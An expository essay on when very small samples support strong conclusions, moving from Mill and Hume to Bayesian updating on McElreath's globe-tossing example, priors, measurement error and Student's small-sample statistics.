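# When Very Small Samples Support Strong Conclusions

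## Why one case can settle some questions and not others

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A cook tastes one spoonful to decide whether the pot needs salt, and a pollster questions a thousand voters to forecast an election. Statisticians call the observed cases the sample. Introductory courses usually advise making the sample large, because chance influences a small sample more than a large one. That advice is sound, but some questions don't need a large sample. One spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred, while a pollster could not forecast an election from one voter.

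The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this puzzle in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, readers who trust the chemist's accuracy accept that every other sample will behave the same way, although the evidence is a single specimen. Yet all the black crows anyone has ever seen do not establish that every crow is black, because one reliable witness who had caught and examined a grey one in some half-explored region would outweigh them. "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", Mill asked, when in other cases countless agreeing instances establish so little? He thought that whoever could answer this question had solved the problem of induction.

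Mill's discussion contains much of an answer. He observed that anyone who wants the chemist to repeat the experiment doubts whether it was done properly, not whether a proper experiment would be conclusive. Doubting an observation is therefore different from doubting that other cases resemble it. He also compared two generalisations with similar support. Europeans had believed for thousands of years that all swans are white, and they were wrong. They had also believed, despite the testimony of the Roman naturalist Pliny, that no men have heads growing beneath their shoulders. Mill thought they were right about this because a bird's colour is more likely to vary than the position of a man's main organs. Counting swans or men could not support that judgement, which rests on knowing which properties tend to vary within a species. Nor does it require all of nature to be regular. Mill noted that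 astronomers could still generalise about the planets even if the weather were a matter of chance.

A century earlier, David Hume had remarked in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. He asked what reasoning could draw a different conclusion from one instance than from a hundred instances exactly like it. He could find none, and held that conclusions from experience do not rest on reasoning at all. Part of his question is easy to answer, because a hundred eggs show how much eggs differ from one another, which a single egg cannot show. The harder question is why unobserved things should resemble observed ones in any respect. Statistical methods assume some such resemblance without justifying it.

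How much eggs differ depends on which property is measured. Anene, Akter and colleagues (2020), in *Variation and Association of Hen Performance and Egg Quality Traits*, followed 455 hens of one commercial breed, all on the same diet, for six weeks. Egg weight averaged 61 grams and typically varied by about 6%, ranging from 48 to 78 grams. The height of the white in a broken egg, a common measure of quality, varied by 14%.

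The traditional rule of induction, "Some As are B, therefore all As are B", has the same form whether the As are electrons or swans. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, found that neither this rule nor its more elaborate descendants give a systematic way to tell strong support from weak. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, attributed much of the difference to beliefs about how much a kind of thing varies in a given respect. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring a Pacific island and finding one, three or twenty examples of something new. When told that a single sample of "floridium", a supposed rare element, burned with a green flame, students most commonly estimated that 100% of floridium would do so. Students who read of twenty blue birds of a new species, or twenty obese men of one tribe,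 generalised less boldly than students who read of one piece of floridium. The experiment shows how people reason, but whether they are right depends on whether elements, birds and tribesmen are as uniform or as varied as they suppose.

The short answer to Mill is that the strength of a conclusion depends on the noise in each observation, the real differences between the cases, and what the observer knew beforehand, as well as on the number of cases.

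### The basic terms

A *unit* is one of the things studied, such as an egg being weighed. The *population* is all the units the conclusion is meant to cover, such as all the eggs a farm sells this month. If a cook weighs the same egg five times on a cheap scale, the readings will differ slightly. This variation between repeated observations of the same unit is *noise*. The eggs' true weights also differ, and this variation between units is *heterogeneity*.

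The *standard deviation* measures the size of either kind of variation. It is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average (exactly, the square root of the average squared distance). When values follow the bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and τ is that of the true differences between units. Suppose that σ is 1 gram and τ is 4 grams, which is close to the spread among the hens' eggs. If we weigh one randomly chosen egg once, the result will differ from the farm's average because of both the noise in the weighing and the differences between eggs. Independent variations combine by their squares, so the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 grams. Nearly all of it comes from the differences between eggs, so a better scale would hardly reduce it.

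The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. For an average of n independent observations, it equals their standard deviation divided by √n. If the cook weighs one egg four times and averages the readings, the standard error for that egg's weight is 1/√4, or half a gram. If the cook weighs sixteen randomly chosen eggs once each, the standard error for the farm's average is 4.1/√16, or about one gram. Weighing more eggs would shrink this standard error further, but the standard deviation between eggs would stay near 4 grams.

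Other questions have a yes or no for an answer, such as whether a particular egg is stale. Suppose that one egg in ten in the refrigerator is stale. The *prior* probability, the one that holds before any test, is then 10%. The cook puts the egg in water and it floats, as stale eggs tend to do because the pocket of air inside them grows with age. Suppose further that 90% of stale eggs float and 3% of fresh ones. The *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.90/0.03 = 30. The *posterior* probability is the one that holds after the observation, and Bayes' rule gives it most simply in terms of odds, the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it:

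posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the floating egg, the odds that it is stale are 1/9 × 30 = 10/3, so a single observation has raised the probability from 10% to 77%. If one egg in a thousand were stale, the same observation would raise the probability to only about 3%.

When observations are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. It takes 36 observations with a ratio of 1.1 each to match one with a ratio of 30. If each ratio is exactly 1, no number of observations can favor either hypothesis. Suppose that grey crows, if they exist, live only in unexplored country. A black crow in an English field is then just as probable whether or not grey crows exist, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Mill's condition for concluding that there are no exceptions was that people have reason to believe they would have known of any.

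### This unit, the next unit and all units

A small sample may be used to draw a conclusion about the unit observed, the next unit, or all the units in a population. The same data can be strong evidence for one of these conclusions and weak evidence for another. Most logicians have used "induction" to mean the step to all units, but Norton notes a minority tradition that defined it as the step from past instances to the next one.

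Lung measurements in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrate the difference. Twenty-eight schoolchildren blew into a meter that records peak flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Each child gave four readings after a practice blow. Readings from the same child varied with a standard deviation σ of 19.6 litres per minute. The children's true values, the averages that very many readings would give, had a standard deviation τ of 57.4 litres per minute.

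One of the children blew 320, 330, 330 and 330, an average of about 328. The standard error for this child is 19.6/√4, or 9.8, so four readings are enough to show that the child's true value very probably lies within 19 litres of the average, between 308 and 347.

Suppose a nurse wants to predict the next child's true value from these four readings alone. Both the first child and the next may be far from typical, so the variance between children counts twice. The standard deviation of the prediction error is √(9.8² + 2 × 57.4²), or about 82, and the 95% margin is 160 litres either way. The prediction therefore runs from 168 to 488, a range that includes the averages of all 28 actual children, which ran from 203 to 460. If the nurse instead wants to estimate the average of all such children, the variance between children counts only once, and the margin is 114 litres.

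Further readings of the same child would barely narrow the margin of error on the average for all children. A thousand would determine that child's value almost exactly but still leave a margin of about 112 litres. A researcher also could not discover this from the four readings, because they contain no information about how much children differ. The figure for τ came from measuring many children, so a researcher who had measured only the first child would have to get it from another source.

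In Mill's example, the chemist already believes that the substance is a *uniform kind*, a class whose members all share the same value of the property in question. For such a class, τ is zero. If children were a uniform kind in their peak flow, the margin would be 19 litres for this child, the next child and the average of all children, and four readings of one child would settle all three questions equally well.

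Data can also support a strong conclusion about a population's average but only a weak one about its individual members. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of fasting blood sugar in 36 randomly selected people. The average is 106 milligrams per decilitre, the standard deviation is 30 and the standard error is 30/√36, or 5. The population's average therefore probably lies between 96 and 116, while individuals range from about 46 to 166. Readers who see only the narrower interval can easily mistake it for the range of individual values. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) found in three randomised experiments that the usual emphasis on the precision of estimates can make people substantially misjudge what results imply. The experiments also found that even experts confuse that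 precision with the predictability of individual outcomes.

### Predictable mechanisms and predictable outcomes

Someone may understand exactly how a process works and still be unable to say what it will do next. A fair coin's mechanism is predictable in the sense that the probability of heads is one half on every toss of any fair coin, but the outcome of the next toss is as uncertain as a two-way outcome can be. The total over many tosses is predictable again. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. Nisbett and colleagues report, from the work of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, that by the age of about eleven many children understand that single events can be uncertain while their totals are highly predictable.

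Conversely, people often know that an outcome is dependable without being able to explain the mechanism. Norton points out that people knew salting preserves food long before they knew of the micro-organisms that salt destroys.

Cases that are alike can still require many observations, as coins show. Fair coins all have the same probability of heads, and nobody misreads a coin that has landed, yet one toss reveals very little about that probability because each toss is a very noisy observation of it. If heads is scored as 1 and tails as 0, a single toss has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1. The standard error for the proportion of heads is still 0.25 after four tosses, and it takes a hundred tosses to bring it down to 0.05. The same kind of noise arises when the statistician Richard McElreath has students toss an inflatable globe and estimate from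 a few catches how much of it is water.

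## Updating on nine tosses of a globe

In *Statistical Rethinking*, a textbook of Bayesian statistics, McElreath (2015) says he first came across the globe exercise in the work of Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan. Bayesian statisticians give every possible answer a probability and use Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities as observations come in. Before turning to the globe, McElreath demonstrates this with a bag of marbles, where revising the probabilities requires only counting.

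### Counting the ways

Suppose a bag holds four marbles, each blue or white. It could hold from zero to four blue marbles, so there are five possible combinations. Someone draws a marble, notes its colour, puts it back and shakes the bag, and does this three times. The draws are blue, white, blue.

McElreath counts the ways each candidate could produce this sequence. If the bag holds one blue marble and three white ones, the first draw can be blue in one way, the second white in three ways and the third blue in one way. That makes 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 ways, out of the 64 ways three draws from four marbles can go. The table gives the counts for all five candidates, together with two later revisions.

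| Blue marbles in the bag | Ways to draw blue, white, blue | Posterior probability | Ways after a fourth draw, also blue | Ways after news from the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 4 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.15 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 0.40 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| 3 | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 | 0.45 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 27 × 1 = 27 |
| 4 | 4 × 0 × 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

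If the five bags were equally probable beforehand, dividing each count by the total of 20 gives the posterior probabilities. The three draws rule out two of the bags with certainty, but they barely distinguish the bag with three blue marbles from the bag with two, because the likelihood ratio is only 9/8.

To include a fourth draw, McElreath multiplies each bag's old count by the number of ways to draw the new marble from that bag, so the old posterior serves as the new prior. Other kinds of information enter the same way. Suppose someone at the factory says that blue marbles are rare, and that for every bag with three of them, the factory makes two bags with two and three bags with one. After only four draws, multiplying by these numbers is enough to change the most probable bag from the one with three blue marbles to the one with two, which leads by 47% to 40%.

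### Nine tosses, one at a time

The unknown is p, the share of the globe's surface that is water. A student tosses the globe, catches it and records whether their right index finger is touching water (W) or land (L). McElreath's nine tosses are W L W W W L W L W, or six waters and three lands. He assumes that p is fixed, that each toss gives water with probability p, and that no toss influences another.

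If p could only be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, the globe would be equivalent to a bag of four marbles. Code in McElreath's *Video lecture 2 (Garden of Forking Data)* counts the ways each value could produce the nine tosses, and the totals are 0, 27, 512, 729 and 0. The three middle values then have probabilities of about 2%, 40% and 57%.

On a real globe p can be any number between 0 and 1, and a formula replaces the counting. The probability of six waters in nine independent tosses is

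84 × p⁶ × (1 − p)³

This is the binomial formula, and 84 is the number of orders in which six waters and three lands can occur. The formula gives a probability of 0.27 if p is 0.7, 0.16 if p is 0.5 and 0.02 if p is 0.3.

McElreath starts with a flat prior, which treats all values of p alike. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a curve proportional to p⁶(1 − p)³, which is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, so the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). To update, the observer adds 1 to a for each water and 1 to b for each land. The mean is m = a/(a + b), and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)). This standard deviation describes the observer's uncertainty about one fixed number, so it serves as a standard error and is neither σ nor τ.

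| Toss | Result | Distribution of p | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that water covers less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 1 | W | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 2 | L | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 50% |
| 3 | W | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 4 | W | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 19% |
| 5 | W | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 6 | L | Beta(5, 3) | 0.63 | 0.16 | 23% |
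| 7 | W | Beta(6, 3) | 0.67 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 8 | L | Beta(6, 4) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 9 | W | Beta(7, 4) | 0.64 | 0.14 | 17% |

The first toss shows water, which a globe with no water could not produce, so the probability of p = 0 falls to exactly zero. The second toss shows land, which rules out p = 1 in the same way. After that, the tosses only shift the curve and usually narrow it. The observer is more confident that water covers over half the globe after five tosses than after nine. McElreath writes that the peak of the curve rises with every toss, but with these data it falls after each of the three lands. More data make an observer surer on average, but not after every toss.

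The order of the tosses does not affect the final result. Any sequence of six waters and three lands ends at Beta(7, 4), because the model treats the tosses as interchangeable.

### How much the nine tosses settle

After nine tosses, the standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.14 and the mean is 0.64, reasonably close to the true share of water on Earth, which is about 0.7. The estimate is valid but still imprecise. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 35% to 88%, and McElreath (2020), in the second edition of *Statistical Rethinking*, calculates a 17% chance that water covers less than half the globe.

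The reason is that each toss is noisy. When p is 0.7, a single toss, scored 1 for water and 0 for land, has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46, and the proportion of water in nine tosses has a standard error of 0.15. If each student in a class tossed this globe nine times, about one in ten would record more land than water without making a mistake.

As with a coin, the mechanism is predictable even though the next outcome is not. Because p stays the same and the tosses are independent, a student can combine all nine results to estimate p, and another student's tosses tomorrow would be evidence about the same p. The probability that the next toss gives water is the posterior mean, 0.64. Even an observer who knew that p was exactly 0.7 could only predict water with probability 0.7. All nine tosses are of a single globe, so they reveal little about other planets, which may have quite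 different shares of water.

With very few tosses, the choice of which single number to report makes a difference. In McElreath's example of three waters in three tosses, the most probable value of p is 1, the median is 0.84 and the mean is 0.80. He prefers to treat the whole distribution as the estimate, since none of these numbers shows how wide and lopsided the distribution is.

### Changing the candidates

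The same nine tosses can be much stronger evidence if the question is coarser. Suppose the globe came from a shop that sells only two models, one with 70% water and one with 30%. Each water is 7/3 times as probable on the first model as on the second, and each land is 3/7 times as probable. The three lands cancel three of the six waters, and the other three give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)³, or 12.7. If the two models were equally common, the probability of the 70% globe is 93%.

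The tosses are as noisy as before, but the candidate globes differ enough for nine tosses to distinguish them. If the shop sold globes with 70% and 60% water, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, and the student would have learned almost nothing.

If one candidate is a globe covered entirely in water, a single land result eliminates it, however many water results came before, because that candidate gives land a probability of zero. This is the clearest case in which one observation settles a question. Evidence for the all-water globe builds up slowly. Each water result is only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times more probable on an all-water globe than on one with 70% water, so six in a row favour the all-water globe by just 8.5 to 1.

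McElreath sets a similar exercise with two globes, one of the Earth, which is 70% water, and one of Mars, which is all land. Someone picks a globe at random, tosses it and reports land. The probability that the globe was the Earth falls from 50% to 23%. A report of water would have raised it to 100%. How informative a single toss is therefore depends on its result as well as on the globes being compared.

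A flat prior over all values of p gives no special weight to globes that are all water or all land. With a prior that gave them special weight, a short run of identical results could support a much stronger conclusion.

### Comparing the prior with the posterior

McElreath uses the flat prior for illustration and says that it is hardly ever the best one. Most people know that the Earth has more water than land, and one of his alternatives reflects this by ruling out any share of water below one half and treating the rest as equally likely. Its standard deviation before any toss is 0.14, the same, to two decimals, as the flat-prior observer's after nine tosses. The same nine tosses reduce it to 0.10.

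An observer who starts with Beta(14, 6) has a prior with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After the nine tosses, the distribution is Beta(20, 9), with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.084. Most of that precision was there before the first toss, though someone who saw only the final distribution might attribute it to the nine tosses.

| Prior | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after | Chance of less than half water, before | Chance after |
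|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 50% | 17% |
| Flat above one half | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Beta(14, 6) | 0.10 | 0.084 | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Anyone who meets a confident conclusion from a small sample can compare the width of the distribution before and after the data. If the two widths are nearly the same, the confidence came from the prior, and the source of the prior needs examining. In the second row, for instance, the 0% after nine tosses comes entirely from the prior, and no run of lands, however long, could have changed it.

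A strong prior may still be justified. An observer who began with a flat prior and had already seen 13 waters and 5 lands would hold exactly Beta(14, 6), and would be right to use it. Someone could also arrive at Beta(14, 6) by guessing, without the data from those eighteen tosses to support it.

The prior can also change how much the same tosses shift the odds. The tosses multiplied the odds that water covers more than half the globe by nearly five under the flat prior, but by less than two under Beta(14, 6). The second observer had already dismissed the very dry globes, so the remaining possibilities below one half were close to one half, and six waters in nine tosses would not be surprising on such a globe.

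McElreath grants critics' long-standing objection that a free choice of prior allows any answer, but points out that readers can easily discover a loaded prior. He advises anyone without a strong argument for one prior to try several and see how much the conclusion changes. With nine tosses, moving from the flat prior to Beta(14, 6) raises the posterior mean only from 0.64 to 0.69, but it cuts the chance of a mostly dry globe from 17% to under 2%. Someone reporting these tosses could safely say that the share of water is probably around two thirds, but would need to state the prior when giving the chance of a mostly dry globe.

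### An observer who makes mistakes

The globe example is the same in the first and second editions of the book. *Statistical rethinking 2 with brms and the tidyverse* (Kurz, 2026), a companion to the second edition, reworks its calculations with other software. McElreath's later lectures build more around the example. *Lecture 2*, one set of notes on the globe lecture, presents the example as a causal diagram, with arrows from p and the number of tosses to the counts of water and land. According to the reader's notes *Small and Large Worlds*, McElreath plans a third edition that will have students test a method on simulated data before applying it to real data, as his 2023 lectures do.

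In such a test, the student picks values of p, including the extremes, simulates nine tosses for each and compares the resulting estimate with the chosen value. If p is 1, all nine tosses are water, yet the flat prior leads to a posterior mean of 10/11, or 0.91. The method is working correctly, and the student learns how far a flat prior pulls an estimate from a small sample towards 0.5.

The 2023 lectures also drop the assumption that the observer always reads the globe correctly. Robitaille (2023), in *Lecture 02 Notes*, records the advice that it is better to model measurement error than to ignore it. For the globe this takes one more line of algebra. Let x be the probability that the observer writes down the wrong surface. A recorded water is then either a real water that the observer read correctly or a land that the observer misread, and its probability is

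q = p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x

The likelihood uses q in place of p. If x is one half, q is one half whatever the globe looks like, so the record contains no information about the globe.

Suppose the observer misreads one toss in ten at random. The ratio in favour of the 70% globe over the 30% globe falls from 12.7 to 7.3. If p can take any value and the prior is flat, the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.17. The chance that water covers less than half the globe hardly changes, because random errors move the expected share of tosses recorded as water closer to one half but not past it.

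Errors most weaken conclusions that rest on a single observation. One recorded land no longer rules out the all-water globe, because the observer may have misread it. If the error rate is 5%, the observer records land on 5% of tosses of an all-water globe and 32% of tosses of a globe that is 70% water, so the likelihood ratio is 6.4. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio is about 30. The observer's reliability therefore limits how much one toss can prove, even when one of the candidate globes has no land at all.

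More tosses do not correct for errors that the analyst has left out of the model. If water covers 70% of the globe and one toss in ten is recorded wrongly, the recorded share of water settles at 66%. An analyst who ignores these errors will become more and more certain that water covers about 66% of the globe.

### Is there a minimum sample size?

McElreath writes that "Bayesian estimates are valid for any sample size." Many researchers have learned instead that a sample needs some minimum number of observations, often thirty, before they can draw any statistical conclusions from it. McElreath calls the rule of thirty a superstition. He traces such rules to other methods, which are justified by how they behave in very large samples, so their behaviour in small samples is in doubt.

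He illustrates the danger with a common shortcut that replaces the posterior with a bell curve. For the nine tosses, the curve is centred at 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so it puts nearly 2% of the probability on globes with more than 100% water. The exact posterior gives such globes no probability, even after one toss. With 36 tosses in the same proportions, the bell curve and the exact posterior are almost the same.

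"Valid" here means only that the posterior follows correctly from the prior, the likelihood and the data. In that sense, even an estimate from no tosses is valid, since it is just the prior. McElreath acknowledges that the result depends on the prior and that a bad prior will mislead. The smaller the sample, the less the data can correct a bad prior.

This argument also overstates the contrast with other methods. Rethink Priorities' *Ch 2. Small/Large Worlds*, a set of notes on the book by a research organisation, says that some non-Bayesian procedures, such as Fisher's exact test, need no large-sample approximation either. The test compares two groups by counting the possible arrangements of their results. Suppose that four tosses of one globe all give water and four tosses of another all give land. If the two globes had the same share of water, all 70 ways of arranging the four waters among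 the eight tosses would be equally probable. Only one arrangement puts every water on the first globe, so the probability of that result is 1/70, or 1.4%. The calculation is exact for eight tosses and involves no prior.

An exact method also exists for a single globe. In 1934 the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a way to calculate intervals that contain the true proportion at least 95% of the time, whatever that proportion is and however small the sample. For six water results in nine tosses, their interval runs from 30% to 93%, compared with 35% to 88% using the flat prior. After a single toss landing on water, the exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 16% to 99%.

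Neither school needs a minimum sample size, though one toss provides little information under either. Clopper and Pearson guarantee how often their method succeeds over many uses, while a Bayesian gives a probability for this particular globe but needs a prior to do so. The prior is a burden when little is known beforehand, but otherwise it is the Bayesian's main advantage in a small sample, because knowledge of the factory or the shop can go into the calculation. McElreath says that both kinds of statistician rely on assumptions to get their results. Both calculations also assume that p is fixed and the tosses are independent.

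### Small worlds and large worlds

McElreath calls the model and its assumptions a *small world*, and the setting in which someone uses it the *large world*. He takes the distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage and illustrates it with Christopher Columbus, who believed that the Earth measured 30,000 km around when it measures 40,000. Columbus's plan was sound in his small world, where Asia lay only a little to the west of California, within reach of his supplies. In the large world Asia was too far away, and he survived because he reached a continent that his plan had not allowed for.

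In a small world the analyst has listed every possibility. Bayes' rule then makes the best possible use of the data, but only among the possibilities on the list. Suppose a globe from the shop that supposedly sells only 70% and 30% globes is actually half water. In about half of all sets of nine tosses, the calculation will favour one of the two wrong candidates by 12.7 to 1 or more, and the student can't tell from that ratio that both are wrong. The 17% chance of a mostly dry globe is also a small-world number, which holds if the prior is reasonable, the observer reads the globe correctly and the tosses are independent.

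The last of these conditions may not hold. McElreath notes that the Pacific covers about half of the globe. If a student barely spins the globe, a finger that has just touched the Pacific is likely to touch it again, so nine such tosses give less information than nine independent ones. To look for patterns of this kind, he simulates many sets of nine tosses from the fitted model and compares their longest runs and numbers of switches between water and land with those of the real sequence. The original calculation ignored both features. The longest run in the real sequence is three waters, which is also the most common longest run in the simulations. But the real sequence switches six times, more than most of the simulated ones.

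Six is the largest number of switches possible with three lands and six waters, but 10 of the 84 possible orders have that many, so independent tosses with these totals would switch six times about one time in eight. Tosses that tend to repeat would each carry less information. McElreath says the same of tosses that tend to alternate, but if those tosses still give water in proportion p in the long run, their errors partly cancel, and the observed proportion settles down sooner than the model implies. Nine tosses are too few to reveal either pattern reliably, so we have to judge independence by watching how the student throws the globe.

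## How noise sets the number of observations needed

After nine tosses, the share of water was still uncertain by about 0.14. How many tosses would have been enough depends on how accurate the answer needs to be. Call the largest acceptable standard error δ. For the average of n independent observations the standard error is σ/√n, and setting this equal to δ gives

n = (σ/δ)²

On a globe that is 70% water, a single toss has a σ of 0.46, so a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 tosses and a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,100. Suppose a scanner could instead measure the share of blue on the globe's surface with a σ of 0.046. One scan would be as accurate as the average of a hundred tosses. Because the formula squares σ, cutting the noise tenfold reduces the number of observations needed a hundredfold.

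Ku's guide to the statistics of measurement, *Statistical Concepts in Metrology* (1988), applies the rule to choosing between instruments. If one instrument is twice as noisy as another, the average of four of its readings is as precise as one reading from the better instrument.

If the standard error is δ, the estimate will typically miss the true value by about δ. To fall within δ of the true value 95% of the time, the estimate needs a standard error of δ/1.96, which takes nearly four times as many observations. Using far fewer observations can produce misleading results. In simulations on the blog Uncommon Ground, where the difference between two groups was tiny relative to the noise, over 30% of the statistically significant results from samples of ten got the direction of the difference wrong.

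### Adding a reading to a prior

The formula for n ignores what the observer knew beforehand. Suppose that a chemist expects a new compound to melt at about 100 °C, give or take a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and that both this prior and the noise follow the bell curve. If σ is known, the posterior is a bell curve too. Statisticians call 1 divided by the squared standard deviation the *precision*, and precisions simply add:

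1/(posterior sd)² = 1/(prior sd)² + n/σ²

If a thermometer's σ is 1 degree, one reading gives a posterior precision of 1/400 + 1 and a posterior standard deviation of 1.0. If σ is 20 degrees, the precision is 1/400 + 1/400 and the standard deviation falls only from 20 to 14.1. The chemist would need 400 readings with the poor thermometer to match one with the good one.

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the reading, weighted by their precisions. Suppose the thermometer reads 130 °C, and a second chemist had expected the compound to melt at about 60 °C, with the same prior standard deviation.

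| Noise σ | Posterior standard deviation | First chemist's estimate | Second chemist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.0 | 129.9 °C | 129.8 °C |
| 20 degrees | 14.1 | 115 °C | 95 °C |

The chemists' estimates began 40 degrees apart. One good reading brings them to within a tenth of a degree, while one poor reading leaves them 20 degrees apart. When noise is low, a single observation can make the choice of prior almost irrelevant for the sample in the tube, but it doesn't show whether other samples of the compound melt at the same temperature.

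This model does not allow for blunders. If the good thermometer had read 300 °C, the first chemist's estimate would have moved to 299.5 °C, even though the reading would have been ten prior standard deviations from what the chemist expected and a mislabelled tube would be a more plausible explanation. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, warns that its measures of uncertainty do not account for mistakes in recording or analysing data.

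### Evidence for a yes or a no

A test with two possible results has no σ in degrees or grams, but its error rate plays the same part. Take a test that is right 99% of the time, whichever of two hypotheses is true. A result in favour of the true hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and a misleading result has a ratio of 1/99. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average logarithm per observation shows how fast the evidence builds up. If a is the test's accuracy, this *expected log likelihood ratio* is

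a × ln(a/(1 − a)) − (1 − a) × ln(a/(1 − a)) = (2a − 1) × ln(a/(1 − a))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the 99% test, the formula gives an expected log likelihood ratio of 0.98 × 4.595, or 4.50, per observation. Going from even odds to 10,000 to 1 requires a total of ln 10,000, or 9.21, which takes about two observations on average. For a test that is right 60% of the time, the expected log likelihood ratio is 0.2 × 0.405, or 0.081, and reaching the same odds takes about 114 observations.

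| Accuracy of the test | Likelihood ratio of a correct result | Expected log likelihood ratio | Observations needed for 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 4.50 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.76 | 5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.55 | 17 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.081 | 114 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 0.0008 | 11,500 |

The last two rows follow the same square law as σ. A test that is right 60% of the time beats guessing by ten percentage points, while one that is right 51% of the time beats it by one. Because its advantage is a tenth as large, the weaker test needs about a hundred times as many observations.

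These figures are averages. Two correct results from the 99% test give odds of 9,801 to 1, just short of the target, and a wrong result would cancel a correct one. Luck matters more with the 60% test, where about one run in six leaves the odds at 130 to 1 or lower after 114 observations.

Measurements can also decide between two hypotheses. If the hypotheses predict values that differ by d, each reading has an expected log likelihood ratio of d²/(2σ²). Suppose the chemist knows that the sample is one of two compounds whose melting points differ by 10 degrees. With the poor thermometer, it takes about 74 readings to reach a ratio of 10,000 to 1. With the good one, a single reading typically gives a ratio of over a billion billion to 1, so the chance of a mislabelled tube matters far more than the noise.

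### Why three readings cannot establish σ

All these calculations assume that σ is known. The sample standard deviation s (the square root of the sum of squared distances from the average, divided by n − 1) can be far from σ when it is calculated from only a few readings. The child who blew 320, 330, 330 and 330 into the peak-flow meter had an s of 5 litres per minute, but the σ calculated from all 28 children was 19.6. If every child has that σ, about one in fifty sets of four readings would agree this closely by chance, so one such set among 28 children is not surprising. A nurse who saw only this child's readings could not have known that the agreement was luck.

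In *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), the statistician William Gosset, writing as "Student", pointed out that as a sample shrinks, the error in s grows until judgements based on it may become "altogether misleading". He worked out how much to widen the margin around an average when s must be used in place of σ. The table shows the effect for very small samples. Its intervals for σ come from *Confidence interval of a standard deviation*, a page by the statistical software maker GraphPad.

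| Readings | 95% interval for σ | 95% margin for the average, using s | 95% margin if σ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 s to 31.9 s | 9.0 s | 1.4 σ |
| 3 | 0.52 s to 6.29 s | 2.5 s | 1.1 σ |
| 5 | 0.60 s to 2.87 s | 1.2 s | 0.9 σ |
| 10 | 0.69 s to 1.83 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 σ |

The 95% margins for two and three readings are 12.706 s/√2 and 4.303 s/√3. Suppose two readings are 10.0 and 10.2. Student noted that, with no other information, there is an even chance that the true average lies between two such readings. A 95% chance requires an interval from 8.8 to 11.4. If the observer already knew that σ was 0.14, the same as s here, the 95% interval would run only from 9.9 to 10.3.

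The figures in the table assume independent readings and bell-shaped noise. A handful of readings cannot confirm that the noise is bell-shaped. Student made this assumption because a small sample gives no real information about how the noise departs from that shape.

Three readings can give much stronger evidence of high noise than of low noise. Suppose a manufacturer says that σ is 1. If that is true, three readings will have an s above 3 only about once in 8,000 sets, so an s that high would be strong evidence against the claim. But they will have an s below one third about once in ten sets, so a buyer who gets three closely matching readings has little reason to think the instrument is less noisy than advertised.

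Close agreement among readings does not mean that their average is close to the true value. Student showed that, for bell-shaped noise with a given σ, the spread within a sample is uncorrelated with the error of its average. Ku illustrates this with 100 simulated samples of four readings each, calculating a margin for each sample from its own s. In two of the samples the readings agreed very closely, but both intervals missed the true average. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in *Statistical Techniques* (2019) that, in metrologists' general experience, a few measurements look more precise than they are, because large deviations are rare and a short series often contains none.

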